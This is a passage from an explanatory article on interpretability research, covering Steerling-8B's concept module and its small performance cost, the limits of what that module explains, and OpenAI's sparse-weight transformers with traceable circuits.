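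Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because the amount of training also differed, this comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the module, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the module reduces performance only slightly.

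However, the exact sum covers only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers determine how strong each concept is, and the formula does not explain how they do it. If Steerling-8B added 36 and 59, the concept module might show that a concept for arithmetic contributed to the answer, but researchers would still need methods like those in earlier sections to find out whether the model carried the one.

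Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the intermediate steps readable too. In 2025 they trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough for people to follow from one neuron to the next. But the restriction made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep larger models interpretable.
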